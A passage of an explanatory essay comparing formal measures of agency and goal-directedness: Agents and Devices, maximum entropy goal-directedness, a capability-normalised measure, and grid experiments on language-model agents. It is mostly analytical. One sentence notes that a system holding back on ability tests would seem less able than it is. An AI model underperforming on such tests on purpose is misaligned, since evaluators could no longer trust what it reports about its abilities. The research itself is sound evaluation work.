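The straight trip to A looks most like sliding, because an inanimate dot has a one in three chance of going that way and never strays from its course. Turning around rules out sliding, and the long run to B then outweighs the two steps in the wrong direction. The dot in the second row makes more mistakes than the first, but it looks more like an agent because an object without a goal is even less likely to move that way.

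The result for the dance, in the last row, changes completely if an intentional dot can also have a movement as its goal. There are twelve four-step patterns that start and end at the junction. If an intentional dot has a one-in-ten chance of repeating one of these patterns, the dance favours an intentional dot over a wandering one by nearly 400 to 1, while the first two rows hardly change. This calculation is a simple version of Schachner and Carey's argument.

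But a wind-up toy could repeat the same twelve patterns. If the inanimate kind assigns a tenth of its probability to such toys, it explains the dance as well as the intentional kind does, and further rounds will not distinguish them. The observer must then rely on prior expectations or on other evidence, such as Tim's eyes or the machine pushing him. The main practical lesson of the two-level model may be that its result depends heavily on what the modeller includes in each kind before seeing any motion.

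Baker and colleagues described the model of agency as ongoing work and gave no results for it. They did publish a two-level calculation for choosing between M1, M2, M3 and H, but all four assume an agent with goals.

The most closely related model, by some of the same researchers, appears in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019). It combines hypotheses about social agency with limits on what an observer can sense, remember and attend to. The model searches the whole scene in parallel for features of goal-directed movement, then selects some of what it finds for a closer inference about intentions. This fits the evidence that people have to look for a chase, and it treats finding the agents as part of the problem. The model's task is still narrower than classifying any kind of motion as intentional, animate or inanimate.

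No published study seems to have tested the three-way model against people's ratings of agency, so there is no figure for agency attribution to compare with the correlation of 0.97 that M2 achieved for goal attribution in the first maze experiment. A proper test would need clips of agents and of objects that drift, bounce or run on clockwork. It would also need to leave out the cover story and let participants answer that the shape wasn't trying to do anything.

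## Agents and devices: a probability that something is an agent

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) credit the 2009 maze study with showing how to infer intentions automatically, but point out that it doesn't tell an observer whether to call something an agent in the first place. Their own program observes a system's inputs and outputs, then calculates the probability that the system is an agent. They don't try to model how people make this judgment.

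Baker and colleagues sketched three kinds of explanation, and this program uses two of them. A system counts as an *agent* if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues, and as a *device* if the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. Anything can be described in both ways, so the probability reflects which description predicts the behaviour better, given what the observer knows and can compute, and not a hidden fact about what is inside the system.

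The paper discusses three examples informally. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas if we described the stone as wanting to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it gets too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A purely reactive system can therefore be an agent on this definition.

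Orseau and colleagues present the device as a formal version of Dennett's physical stance, and set the design stance aside. The label "physical" seems slightly off, because someone who predicts that a toy car will turn right whenever it meets a wall does not use physics and needs to know only how the toy works.

### Two sets of explanations

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the observer has to judge it by its moves.

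The agent side has four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal prior probabilities. For each goal, the program solves the maze as an MDP and finds the best action, or tied best actions, in every square. It then models the agent as *ε-greedy*, meaning that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and a random one of the others with probability ε. Unlike the softmax rule, this makes serious mistakes as likely as minor ones.

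The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1. The average has an exact formula:

P(moves | goal) = Π 1/b × Π 1/(4 − b) × 1/[(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

Here T is the number of moves, k is how many of them were best moves, and b is the number of actions tied for best at each step. The first product runs over the best moves and the second over all the others. C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the T moves. If an agent makes ten moves, and each is the only best one, the probability is 1/11. With one mistake it falls to 1/330. Random choice among four actions would produce any particular ten moves about one time in a million.

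On the device side, the triangle responds to its *context*, which consists of its last move and the type of square now in front of it. There are six types of square (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons), so there are 24 contexts. A device that never errs has one fixed action for each, which allows about 280 trillion different devices. One of them follows walls by turning whenever it meets one. Devices can err too, so for each context the program averages over every way of dividing the probability among the four actions:

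P(moves | device) = Π 3! × (n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄!) / (n + 3)!

The product runs over the contexts that came up. For each context, n is the number of times it came up, and n₁ to n₄ are the number of times the triangle took each of the four actions in it. In effect, the observer learns the device's rules as it watches. It gives each action a probability of 1/4 the first time a context comes up. If the triangle takes the same action every time in that context, the probability of that action rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

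The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for each side, so these priors cancel out:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

P(moves | agent) is the average of the agent formula over the four goals. This has the same two-level form as Baker and colleagues' sketch.

### Letting an agent change its mind

An agent that heads for one balloon and then turns back for another will look incompetent at reaching either if the observer assumes it has only one goal. Baker and colleagues had found that people readily infer a change of goal here, and Orseau and colleagues wanted their observer to do the same. They used a *switching prior*, a technique from data compression that covers all possible sequences of goals without listing them.

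After step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1). Otherwise it draws again from the full list. This is the rule in model M2 from the 2009 experiments, except that the chance of a new draw shrinks as the path gets longer. At step 20, the chance of switching to one particular goal is 1/21 × 1/4, or 1 in 84. A switch is therefore worth including in an explanation only if it makes the rest of the path at least 84 times as probable. The penalty for an agent that never switches is small, since over 60 steps the prior reduces the probability of its path by a factor of at most about 60.

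The formula for averaging over ε doesn't combine well with switching, so this version uses 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead.

### Six paths

The results are negative log-likelihoods, the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. A lower number means a better prediction, and each extra unit means the path is about 2.7 times less probable. The difference between the two values gives the odds.

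| Path | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, over 250 million to 1 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, over 100 billion to 1 |
| changes goal on the way, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
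| the same path, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 1 trillion to 1 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |

(The posterior printed in the paper for the wall-following path implies odds of only about 30 million to 1, which doesn't match the two likelihoods. Both figures strongly favour a device.)

Each result is the one Orseau and colleagues expected, and the formulas show why. A tight circle involves very few contexts. If the triangle goes round four squares, each of four contexts comes up about six times in 25 steps, and the device formula gives a negative log probability of about 18.1, close to the published figure. None of the four goals helps predict a circle, and the agent explanation does worse than guessing each move at random, which would give 34.7.

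More surprisingly, in the two trips to a balloon, the triangle that wandered for 66 steps gets odds of being an agent about 100 times as high as the one that went straight there. It was less efficient, but it made many more moves, and enough of them were in the right direction for the evidence of a goal to build up. The probability measures how sure the observer should be that a goal explains the path better than a reactive rule does, not how consistently the system pursues the goal. Using it to rank systems by goal-directedness would therefore put the wandering triangle above the direct one.

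The path with the change of goal shows how much the result depends on the prior. The triangle behaves the same way in those two rows of the table, but allowing the agent to switch goals changes the odds from a trillion to 1 for a device to 700 trillion to 1 for an agent. It also lets the observer infer goals along the way. After the triangle turns back, the observer remains unsure which balloon is the new goal, and settles on green only when the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

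The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, but this figure means very little. Either explanation allows for random moves, since a device can favour no action in any context and an agent can have a high ε (the best value was around 0.6). Both explanations predict the path less well than guessing uniformly among the four moves, which gives a negative log probability of 138.6 nats for 100 moves, and the device explanation is slightly less bad. If the observer had a third option, "moves at random", with the same prior as the other two, that option would get about 95% of the probability. Baker and colleagues' sketch could include this option under things that are animate but not acting intentionally.

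### Changing the lists

Orseau and colleagues chose four goals and one family of reactive rules. Modest changes to either can reverse a result.

Suppose the list of goals for the circling triangle includes a fifth, to keep going round this circle. Each of the 25 moves is then the only best one for that goal. The agent side gives the path a probability of at least 1/5 × 1/26, which favours an agent by about 500,000 to 1. An agent would still be favoured unless the new goal's prior was below about 1 in 2.5 million. Schachner and Carey found that people do think of goals like this.

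The choice of device rules matters just as much. Suppose a puck slides along a straight corridor towards the red balloon, and going forward is the best move for that balloon and no other. After ten squares, the path has a probability of 1/44 on the agent side and 1/286 on the device side, where the observer has to learn that the puck keeps going. The odds would be 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, and more than 400 to 1 after 100 squares, even though the puck is about as close as anything in a grid can be to a sliding stone. If the observer instead reserved a tenth of the device prior for things that keep going, the odds after ten squares would be about 4.5 to 1 in favour of a device.

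A goal that the system can't fail to reach predicts its actions no better than guessing, because every action is equally good and the ε-greedy formula gives each a probability of 1/4. An observer with a longer list of goals therefore can't call anything an agent just by choosing such a goal.

Goals tailored to fit the observed behaviour are a harder problem. McGregor and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Agents and Devices*, prove that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it uniquely optimal. One can always suppose the system believes that doing anything else would end its chance of success. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name the 2018 approach as one that has to overcome it. They suspect that explaining a real agent this way would rarely if ever be useful, but their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

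The natural defence is to give complicated goals a low prior. There are 4²⁵ possible sequences of 25 moves, and an observer who spread its prior evenly over goals tailored to each one would again do no better than guessing. A tailored goal helps only if it has a short description, as circling does. But a short description of a path as a goal can usually be turned into a short rule that produces the same path. Whether the observer then says "agent" or "device" may depend on small differences in how it measures the length of goals and rules.

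Orseau and colleagues discuss this problem in the more general version of their theory, which replaces the hand-picked lists with all possible computer programs. Each program has a prior of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, an idea from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. This creates a new difficulty, because one of the device programs is an interpreter that can run any agent. A device program can therefore reproduce any agent's behavior with a fixed number of extra bits, and the agent side's advantage can never exceed that number.

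To weaken the effect, the researchers suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. A device that imitates an agent is then penalised for the time it spends planning. Agents are still not penalised for planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. They present this as one possible adjustment, and it is hard to see a principle that would make two the right factor. Doubling the penalty would also count against any real goal that takes a while to describe. The grid experiments used neither the speed prior nor the doubled penalty.

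Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue from the theory of reinforcement learning that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They say scores based on behaviour show only how well a formal model fits a system, and they object that such methods assume someone can list the possible goals. They also ask how to separate goals that differ only in detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

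Orseau and colleagues could accept most of this, since they subtitle their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency* and describe the probability as subjective throughout. The problem of detail also matters less here than it would for goal attribution. If two goals require the same moves, the observer can't tell which one the system has, but can still conclude that it has one of them.

The dependence of the probability on the observer's assumptions becomes a practical problem when sensible observers disagree. Two people who both think the triangle may have a goal, but disagree about whether that goal can change, would reach opposite conclusions about the same path with enormous confidence. These odds assume that one of the listed explanations is right. If all of them are wrong, the calculation still favors the least bad one, and a small advantage at each step multiplies over a long path into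 odds of trillions to one.

### Agents that make systematic mistakes

Like the softmax rule, the ε-greedy rule treats errors as independent accidents, but it allows some errors that the softmax rule excludes. One example is the maze where a dot spends its only key on the wrong door. Under the softmax rule, a dot that wanted the gem behind the further doors could not make that mistake. An ε-greedy observer would count all three of the dot's moves as ordinary errors for either gem, so the moves would not be evidence for one gem over the other.

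Over a long enough path, systematic mistakes could even lead an observer to classify an agent as a device. Suppose a system pursues a balloon but makes a wrong move on one step in ten, always for the same reason. The ε-greedy model treats these mistakes as random, so the log-probability it assigns to the path falls by an average of about 0.43 per step, or 435 after a thousand steps. A program that reproduced both the pursuit and the mistakes would be penalized once for its length and would then predict every move. If the device hypothesis includes all possible programs, this one must eventually make it more probable than the agent hypothesis. The observer would then judge the system to be less of an agent only because they had found out exactly how it goes wrong.

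Averaging over every value of ε also includes agents that do worse than chance. With four actions and one best move, a random mover chooses the best one a quarter of the time, so any ε above 0.75 describes such an agent. A triangle that consistently avoided the red balloon could therefore count as an agent that wants the balloon but is very bad at getting it. Restricting ε to lower values would prevent this, but the exact formula would no longer apply.

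False beliefs are less of a difficulty in principle, because the general theory allows an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings and to learn about them as it goes. In the grid experiments, however, the modelled agent knows the whole map, so the model would not explain well why the student walked round a building to look for a food truck that wasn't there.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call this the work most closely related to their own measure, which replaces the ε-greedy rule with a maximum-entropy model of behaviour.

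### A comparison still to be made

Orseau and colleagues say they aimed to give a "mostly non-anthropocentric" definition of agency. They add that it would be informative to learn how closely the definition matches human judgments, but they did not ask anyone to judge the six paths.

The paper still relied on human judgment. The researchers introduce running in circles as a prototype of device-like behaviour, and they count it as a success that the program classifies it that way. The only standard for such a claim is what seems obvious to the people making it. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, and absurd results on the six paths would have been a good reason to abandon the method. But the same people chose the paths, the goals and the device rules, so the match between the program's results and their judgment is weak evidence that the method would work on behaviour that nobody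 had designed for it.

How the paths were produced doesn't give an independent answer either. In the simulator, an experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. If someone steered it along the walls by hand to make it look as if it had no purpose, an observer who reported "agent" would be right about the person steering but wrong about the rule the path was meant to illustrate.

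## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The program in *Agents and Devices* gives the probability that a goal explains a path better than a reactive rule does. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on Dennett's intentional stance. A system's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. MEG measures how much better a goal-pursuing model predicts that policy than random choice does, and random choice is the only alternative it considers.

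### A mouse and some cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse then moves left or right. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, like the rewards in an MDP. Here it gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. A softmax mouse with this utility function would do so with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β is log 2, or about 0.69. (All logarithms here are natural.) No other β predicts the mouse better. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this model is

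0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Under random choice, each move has a log probability of log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0.69.

| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
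| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score is the average evidence, in log odds, that each trip gives for cheese-seeking over random choice. Ten trips typically favour cheese-seeking by about 7 to 1 at a score of 0.19, and by about 1,000 to 1 at 0.69.

For a task with many decisions, the definition adds up the evidence from all of them:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P(action | softmax planner) − log (1 / number of actions)]

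The average is over what happens when the system follows its own policy, so situations that it often meets count for more.

The name comes from how MacDermott and colleagues derive the softmax planner. Entropy measures randomness. For every average utility an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so they assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. They prove that in an MDP these policies are exactly the softmax planners, one for each value of β. Psychologists adopted the softmax rule for convenience, but here it follows from a general principle. The principle does not guarantee that real agents make mistakes this way.

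### Finding the best β

In a longer task, the model has to plan. MacDermott and colleagues use *soft value iteration*, which starts from the last decision and works backwards:

value of an action = utility now + average soft value of the next state

soft value of a state = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of each action)

The soft value is a smooth approximation to the value of the best action. If three actions are worth −5, −7 and −7, as at the junction of the T-shaped maze, the soft value is −4.79 at β = 1.04 and approaches −5 as β grows. When β is negative, the soft value instead approaches the value of the worst action as β becomes more negative.

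The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a starting value of β.
2. Run soft value iteration, then apply the softmax rule to get the model's policy.
3. Subtract the model's average utility from the system's.
4. Change β in proportion to the difference, and repeat from step 2 until the two averages match.

The cheese-seeking mouse has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model's average is zero at β = 0, so β has to rise. With a step size of 1, β goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, then settles at 0.69. Predictive accuracy has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still approaches 0.69.

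It follows from step 3 that two policies with the same average utility always get the same score for that utility function. The score is zero at β = 0, and how it changes from there depends on the system only through its average utility. A mouse that never misses cheese on the left but finds only 60% of the cheese on the right also succeeds 80% of the time, and also scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and scores zero, although its behavior is completely predictable. For a known utility function, MEG therefore rescales the system's performance.

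The zero is reasonable for the mouse that always goes left, since its behaviour doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Its score differs from a cheese-seeker's only because the cheese moves. If the cheese were always on the left, both mice would score 0.69. MEG has no equivalent of Orseau and colleagues' devices, so a system that follows a fixed routine can get the maximum score whenever that routine is the best way to reach the goal.

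Researchers who don't know a system's policy can replace the average in the definition with an average over recorded behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues call the result an unbiased estimate, but it is slightly too high on average, because the algorithm picks the β that best fits the sample. A mouse that chooses at random has a true score of zero. An estimate from ten of its trips will be above zero unless the mouse finds the cheese exactly five times, and such estimates average about 0.05. The error shrinks as the recordings get longer.

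### Three proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. Utility has no natural unit, so a measure that depended on the unit would be arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the unit. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.17, but doubling the utilities, to +2 for the cheese and −2 for its absence, would lower the score to −0.12. MEG instead uses the best β, which halves when the utilities double, so the model's predictions stay the same.

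The second result bounds the score. It can't be negative, because the models in the definition include random choice (β = 0). It can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the log of the number of available actions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. When several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal, and the score is usually lower.

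The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. A mouse that makes 100 choices and finds the cheese 60% of the time scores 2.0, while a mouse that makes a single perfect choice scores 0.69. Orseau and colleagues' odds have the same problem. Maximum entropy goal-directedness could be divided by its maximum, which would give 0.03 for the first mouse and 1 for the second, but the definition doesn't include this step.

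The third result is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't influence. If the system's actions don't affect the utility, every policy earns the same average utility, and the most random policy is to choose uniformly at random. The goal-based model then predicts the system's actions no better than random choice. Dennett's lectern therefore scores zero for the goal of staying where it is.

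The limits apply equally to the worst policy. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because the model with β at minus infinity predicts its behaviour perfectly. This also follows from the first result, since we may multiply the utility function by −1. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and a mouse is as unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by luck as it is to find it every time.

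That is a good reason to say the mouse has some goal connected with the cheese, but "goal-directed towards getting cheese" is a strange description of a mouse that flees from it. The researchers mention that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice. The score would then no longer stay the same when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, but that seems a small loss.

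### When nobody knows the goal

Someone might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know which preferences it favours. In such cases, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions. The analyst chooses *target variables*, such as the mouse's final position or whether it gets the cheese, and the class contains every utility function that depends only on them. In practice, the algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search can miss the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound.

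A system's score depends largely on the choice of target variables. The mouse that always goes left scores zero if the target is the cheese, but 0.69 if the target is its position, because a utility function that rewards being on the left predicts its behaviour perfectly. If the target variables include a system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

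Their remedy, leaving the actions out, only partly solves the problem. Suppose a triangle on an open grid keeps circling the same four squares, and the targets are the squares it visits. A utility function that rewards staying on those squares makes two of the four moves attractive at each step. It predicts each move with probability ½ instead of ¼, for a score of 0.69 per step, half the maximum. After 25 steps, the evidence against random choice is over 30 million to 1. Orseau and colleagues used running in circles as their standard example of device-like behaviour.

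Taking the highest score also means that adding utility functions to the class can never lower the result. The 2018 method spreads a prior over the possible goals, so adding goals leaves less probability for the others and can lower the result. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative to restricting the variables, but they don't do so.

They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. A system with plans for next week must therefore seem goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but it also means that a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system wants that outcome for its own sake.

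### Tests in CliffWorld

The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than intended. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. MacDermott and colleagues calculated one score for this reward function and another for an unknown utility function over squares.

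In the first experiment, they made the agent increasingly random, using ε-greedy policies:

| ε | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. The slight rise at the bottom of the middle column may mean that the last policy did worse than random choice, which raises the score.

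The gap between the columns shows that, at ε = 0.1, the neural network found a utility function that predicted the agent far better than the reward the agent was built to pursue. This is probably because the softmax model gives a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but an ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off a cliff as to make a harmless mistake. To make falls likely enough, the model of the true reward needs a low β, which makes its other predictions less accurate. A utility function that penalizes falling less avoids this problem. So the utility function with the highest score may not be the goal that the designer gave the system, even in a grid of 40 squares.

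In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made its task easier by adding goal squares next to the original one:

| Length of goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's behavior well and is harder to satisfy by accident.

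This explanation fits the overall drop from 37.8 to 18.9, though not the small rise at the end. The top row also shows that the search for an unknown utility function can fail to find the best one. If the network can represent the true reward, the right-hand score should be at least 37.8, but it averaged only 34.3.

With one goal square, a perfect agent scores 37.8 for the true reward, and an agent with ε at 0.1 scores 2.4. If the experiments behind the two tables used the same settings, the score drops by over 90%. But someone watching the second agent would probably think it was slightly clumsy, not much less goal-directed.

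MacDermott and colleagues checked their measure by proving that it has properties they thought any such measure should have, and by seeing whether the experiments came out as expected. They did not ask people to judge the agents. The first experiment has a form of ground truth, because the researchers set how random each policy was. But the score for a known reward depends only on average reward, so it was bound to fall as the agents did worse, and average reward alone would have passed the same test.

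### Where the measure stops working

Calculating MEG requires the ability to run other policies in the system's environment. Recordings show what the system did, but not how well a softmax planner would have done in its place. Someone with only a film of a moving dot would have to guess the rules of the dot's environment. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be too slow for large problems.

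They also warn that a score applies only to the situations in which the system was measured. Two policies that differ only in the starting state can have completely different scores if that difference sends them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict a system's behavior well only because it happens to correlate with the system's real goal in the situations measured.

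An obvious test is to change the environment, for example by blocking a route, and see whether the system adapts. Kenton and colleagues earlier defined agents in roughly this way. MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", and that the method only classifies systems as agents or non-agents. They concede that MEG may not generalise to new situations, and suggest measuring it after such changes, which they leave for future work.

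### Absent cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard offer three variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so no route is better than another, and wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that the definition is too permissive because it would count a system as directed towards things outside its influence.

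The objection works against the loose claim that a system is goal-directed if the goal predicts its behaviour well. When there is no cheese, the hypothesis that a mouse is seeking the cheese predicts random movement, which a wandering mouse fits perfectly. But MEG subtracts how well random choice would predict the behaviour, which leaves a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. They are right that all behaviours score the same, but a score of zero means that none of them provides evidence of a goal.

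Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about influence may already cover the stone, and it does. The black hole is less straightforward, because the theorem as stated covers only systems whose decisions have no causal path to their utility, and the mouse's decision does affect where it goes next. But the proof requires only that every policy earn the same average utility, which is also true here. The score can be above zero only if the utility function includes something else, such as how soon the mouse falls in, and then the mouse does have some influence over its utility.

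So MEG gives no false positives in the three cases, but it does miss a real goal. A mouse that searches every corner of a grid for cheese that someone has removed scores zero, the same as a wandering mouse or a stone. People would judge the searching mouse differently, as the food-truck experiment shows.

MacDermott and colleagues could reply that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness, a point they already make about variables that nobody thought to measure. They could also include trials in which there is cheese. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on one side in every trial, but in half of them there is no cheese. Following the smell is still the best policy overall, so a mouse that always follows it scores 0.69, and that score also covers the trials in which it finds nothing. The score then depends on which situations the researcher groups together.

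Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem, using the example of two mice that want the same cheese. The mice move at the same time, but each chooses its move after seeing the other's. MEG is defined on causal diagrams without loops, and here each decision causes the other. If the mice take turns, the loop disappears, and one can score either mouse by treating the other's habits as part of its surroundings. But a mouse may behave differently with a different rival, so the score would describe only how it behaves with its current one. A mouse may also move away from the cheese as a bluff, and representing this would take a model of what each mouse thinks the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such models quickly become too large to compute.

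### Unwilling or unable

One of MEG's creators, Tom Everitt, later helped to develop a measure that separates the pursuit of a goal from the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier approaches, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with success at a task. Given that MEG for a known utility depends only on average utility, this seems fair. Their own formula is

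goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse, as when a mouse runs away from cheese.

Suppose two mice both find the cheese 80% of the time. One always follows its nose, which is right in only 80% of trials. The other always knows where the cheese is but goes the wrong way in 20% of trials. The new measure gives 1 for the first mouse and 0.6 for the second. MEG is 0.19 for both if the researcher records only where the cheese was. If the researcher also records what the first mouse smelled, its MEG rises to 0.69, so MEG can account for poor senses. It can't account for poor planning in the same way, because soft value iteration always plans to the end of the task.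 A dot that wastes its only key because it didn't think ahead would still score as less goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models available in early 2025 on tasks with blocks. In one task, a model had to measure the heights of blocks with a noisy instrument and build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate. Most models did not fully use their abilities across the tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

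The new measure requires separate tests of what a system can do, and a system that holds back on those tests would seem less able than it is. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure might handle the stone and the black hole, but when nothing the system does makes any difference, its formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, whereas MEG is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG inside neural networks, by looking for utility functions that depend on a network's internal states. There seem to be no published results from this, or from using MEG on any system much larger than CliffWorld. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the measure but does not calculate it. The study gave a language model a goal in a grid, compared its moves with the best ones, and examined its internal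 activity for signs of a map and a plan.

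## Language-model agents in grids: checking against an assigned goal

Researchers who tell an agent where to go can check its route against that instruction, without asking onlookers what it seems to want. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn as text. They showed the model the whole map with the goal marked and asked for the shortest route, so they could work out the best moves from any square.

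### How often the agent moved well

The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Obstacle density ran from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze with only one route between any two squares. For each combination of size and density, the agent made ten attempts at each of ten grids, for a total of 3,000 attempts across all combinations. The researchers ended an attempt when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

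*Per-action accuracy* is the share of moves that lie on a shortest route to the goal:

| Grid width | Accuracy | Obstacle density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1 | 66.6% |

The agent's score falls with density partly because denser mazes leave fewer correct moves. On an open grid, two of the four moves are equally good unless the agent is directly in line with the goal, so an agent moving at random could be right almost half the time. In a full maze only one move is right, so random moves would score 25%, still far below the agent's 66.6%.

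The researchers also measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the agent's choices and those of an optimal policy that splits its moves evenly between equally good options. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for choices that never overlap. It rose with both grid size and density. The measure also penalises harmless habits. An agent that always picks the same one of two equally good moves never makes a mistake, but its divergence is 0.31, higher than the 0.11 for an agent that takes the only good move 80% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise. Such ties are most common on open grids, so this penalty can't explain why divergence was higher in dense ones.

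Knowing the agent's assigned goal isn't enough to tell why its accuracy falls. The agent may be less able to solve a hard maze, or may put in less effort than the maze requires. Arghal and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because the model otherwise didn't finish reasoning about the hardest grids within 10,000 tokens (pieces of text). That setting may partly explain the accuracies.

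The researchers also tried hiding each square until the agent came near it, which would have put the agent in a position similar to that of the student looking for a food truck. GPT-OSS-20B doubled back needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a frontier model at the time, made all of these mistakes except running into walls. The researchers dropped this version because they could not tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

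### Mirrored mazes and useless keys

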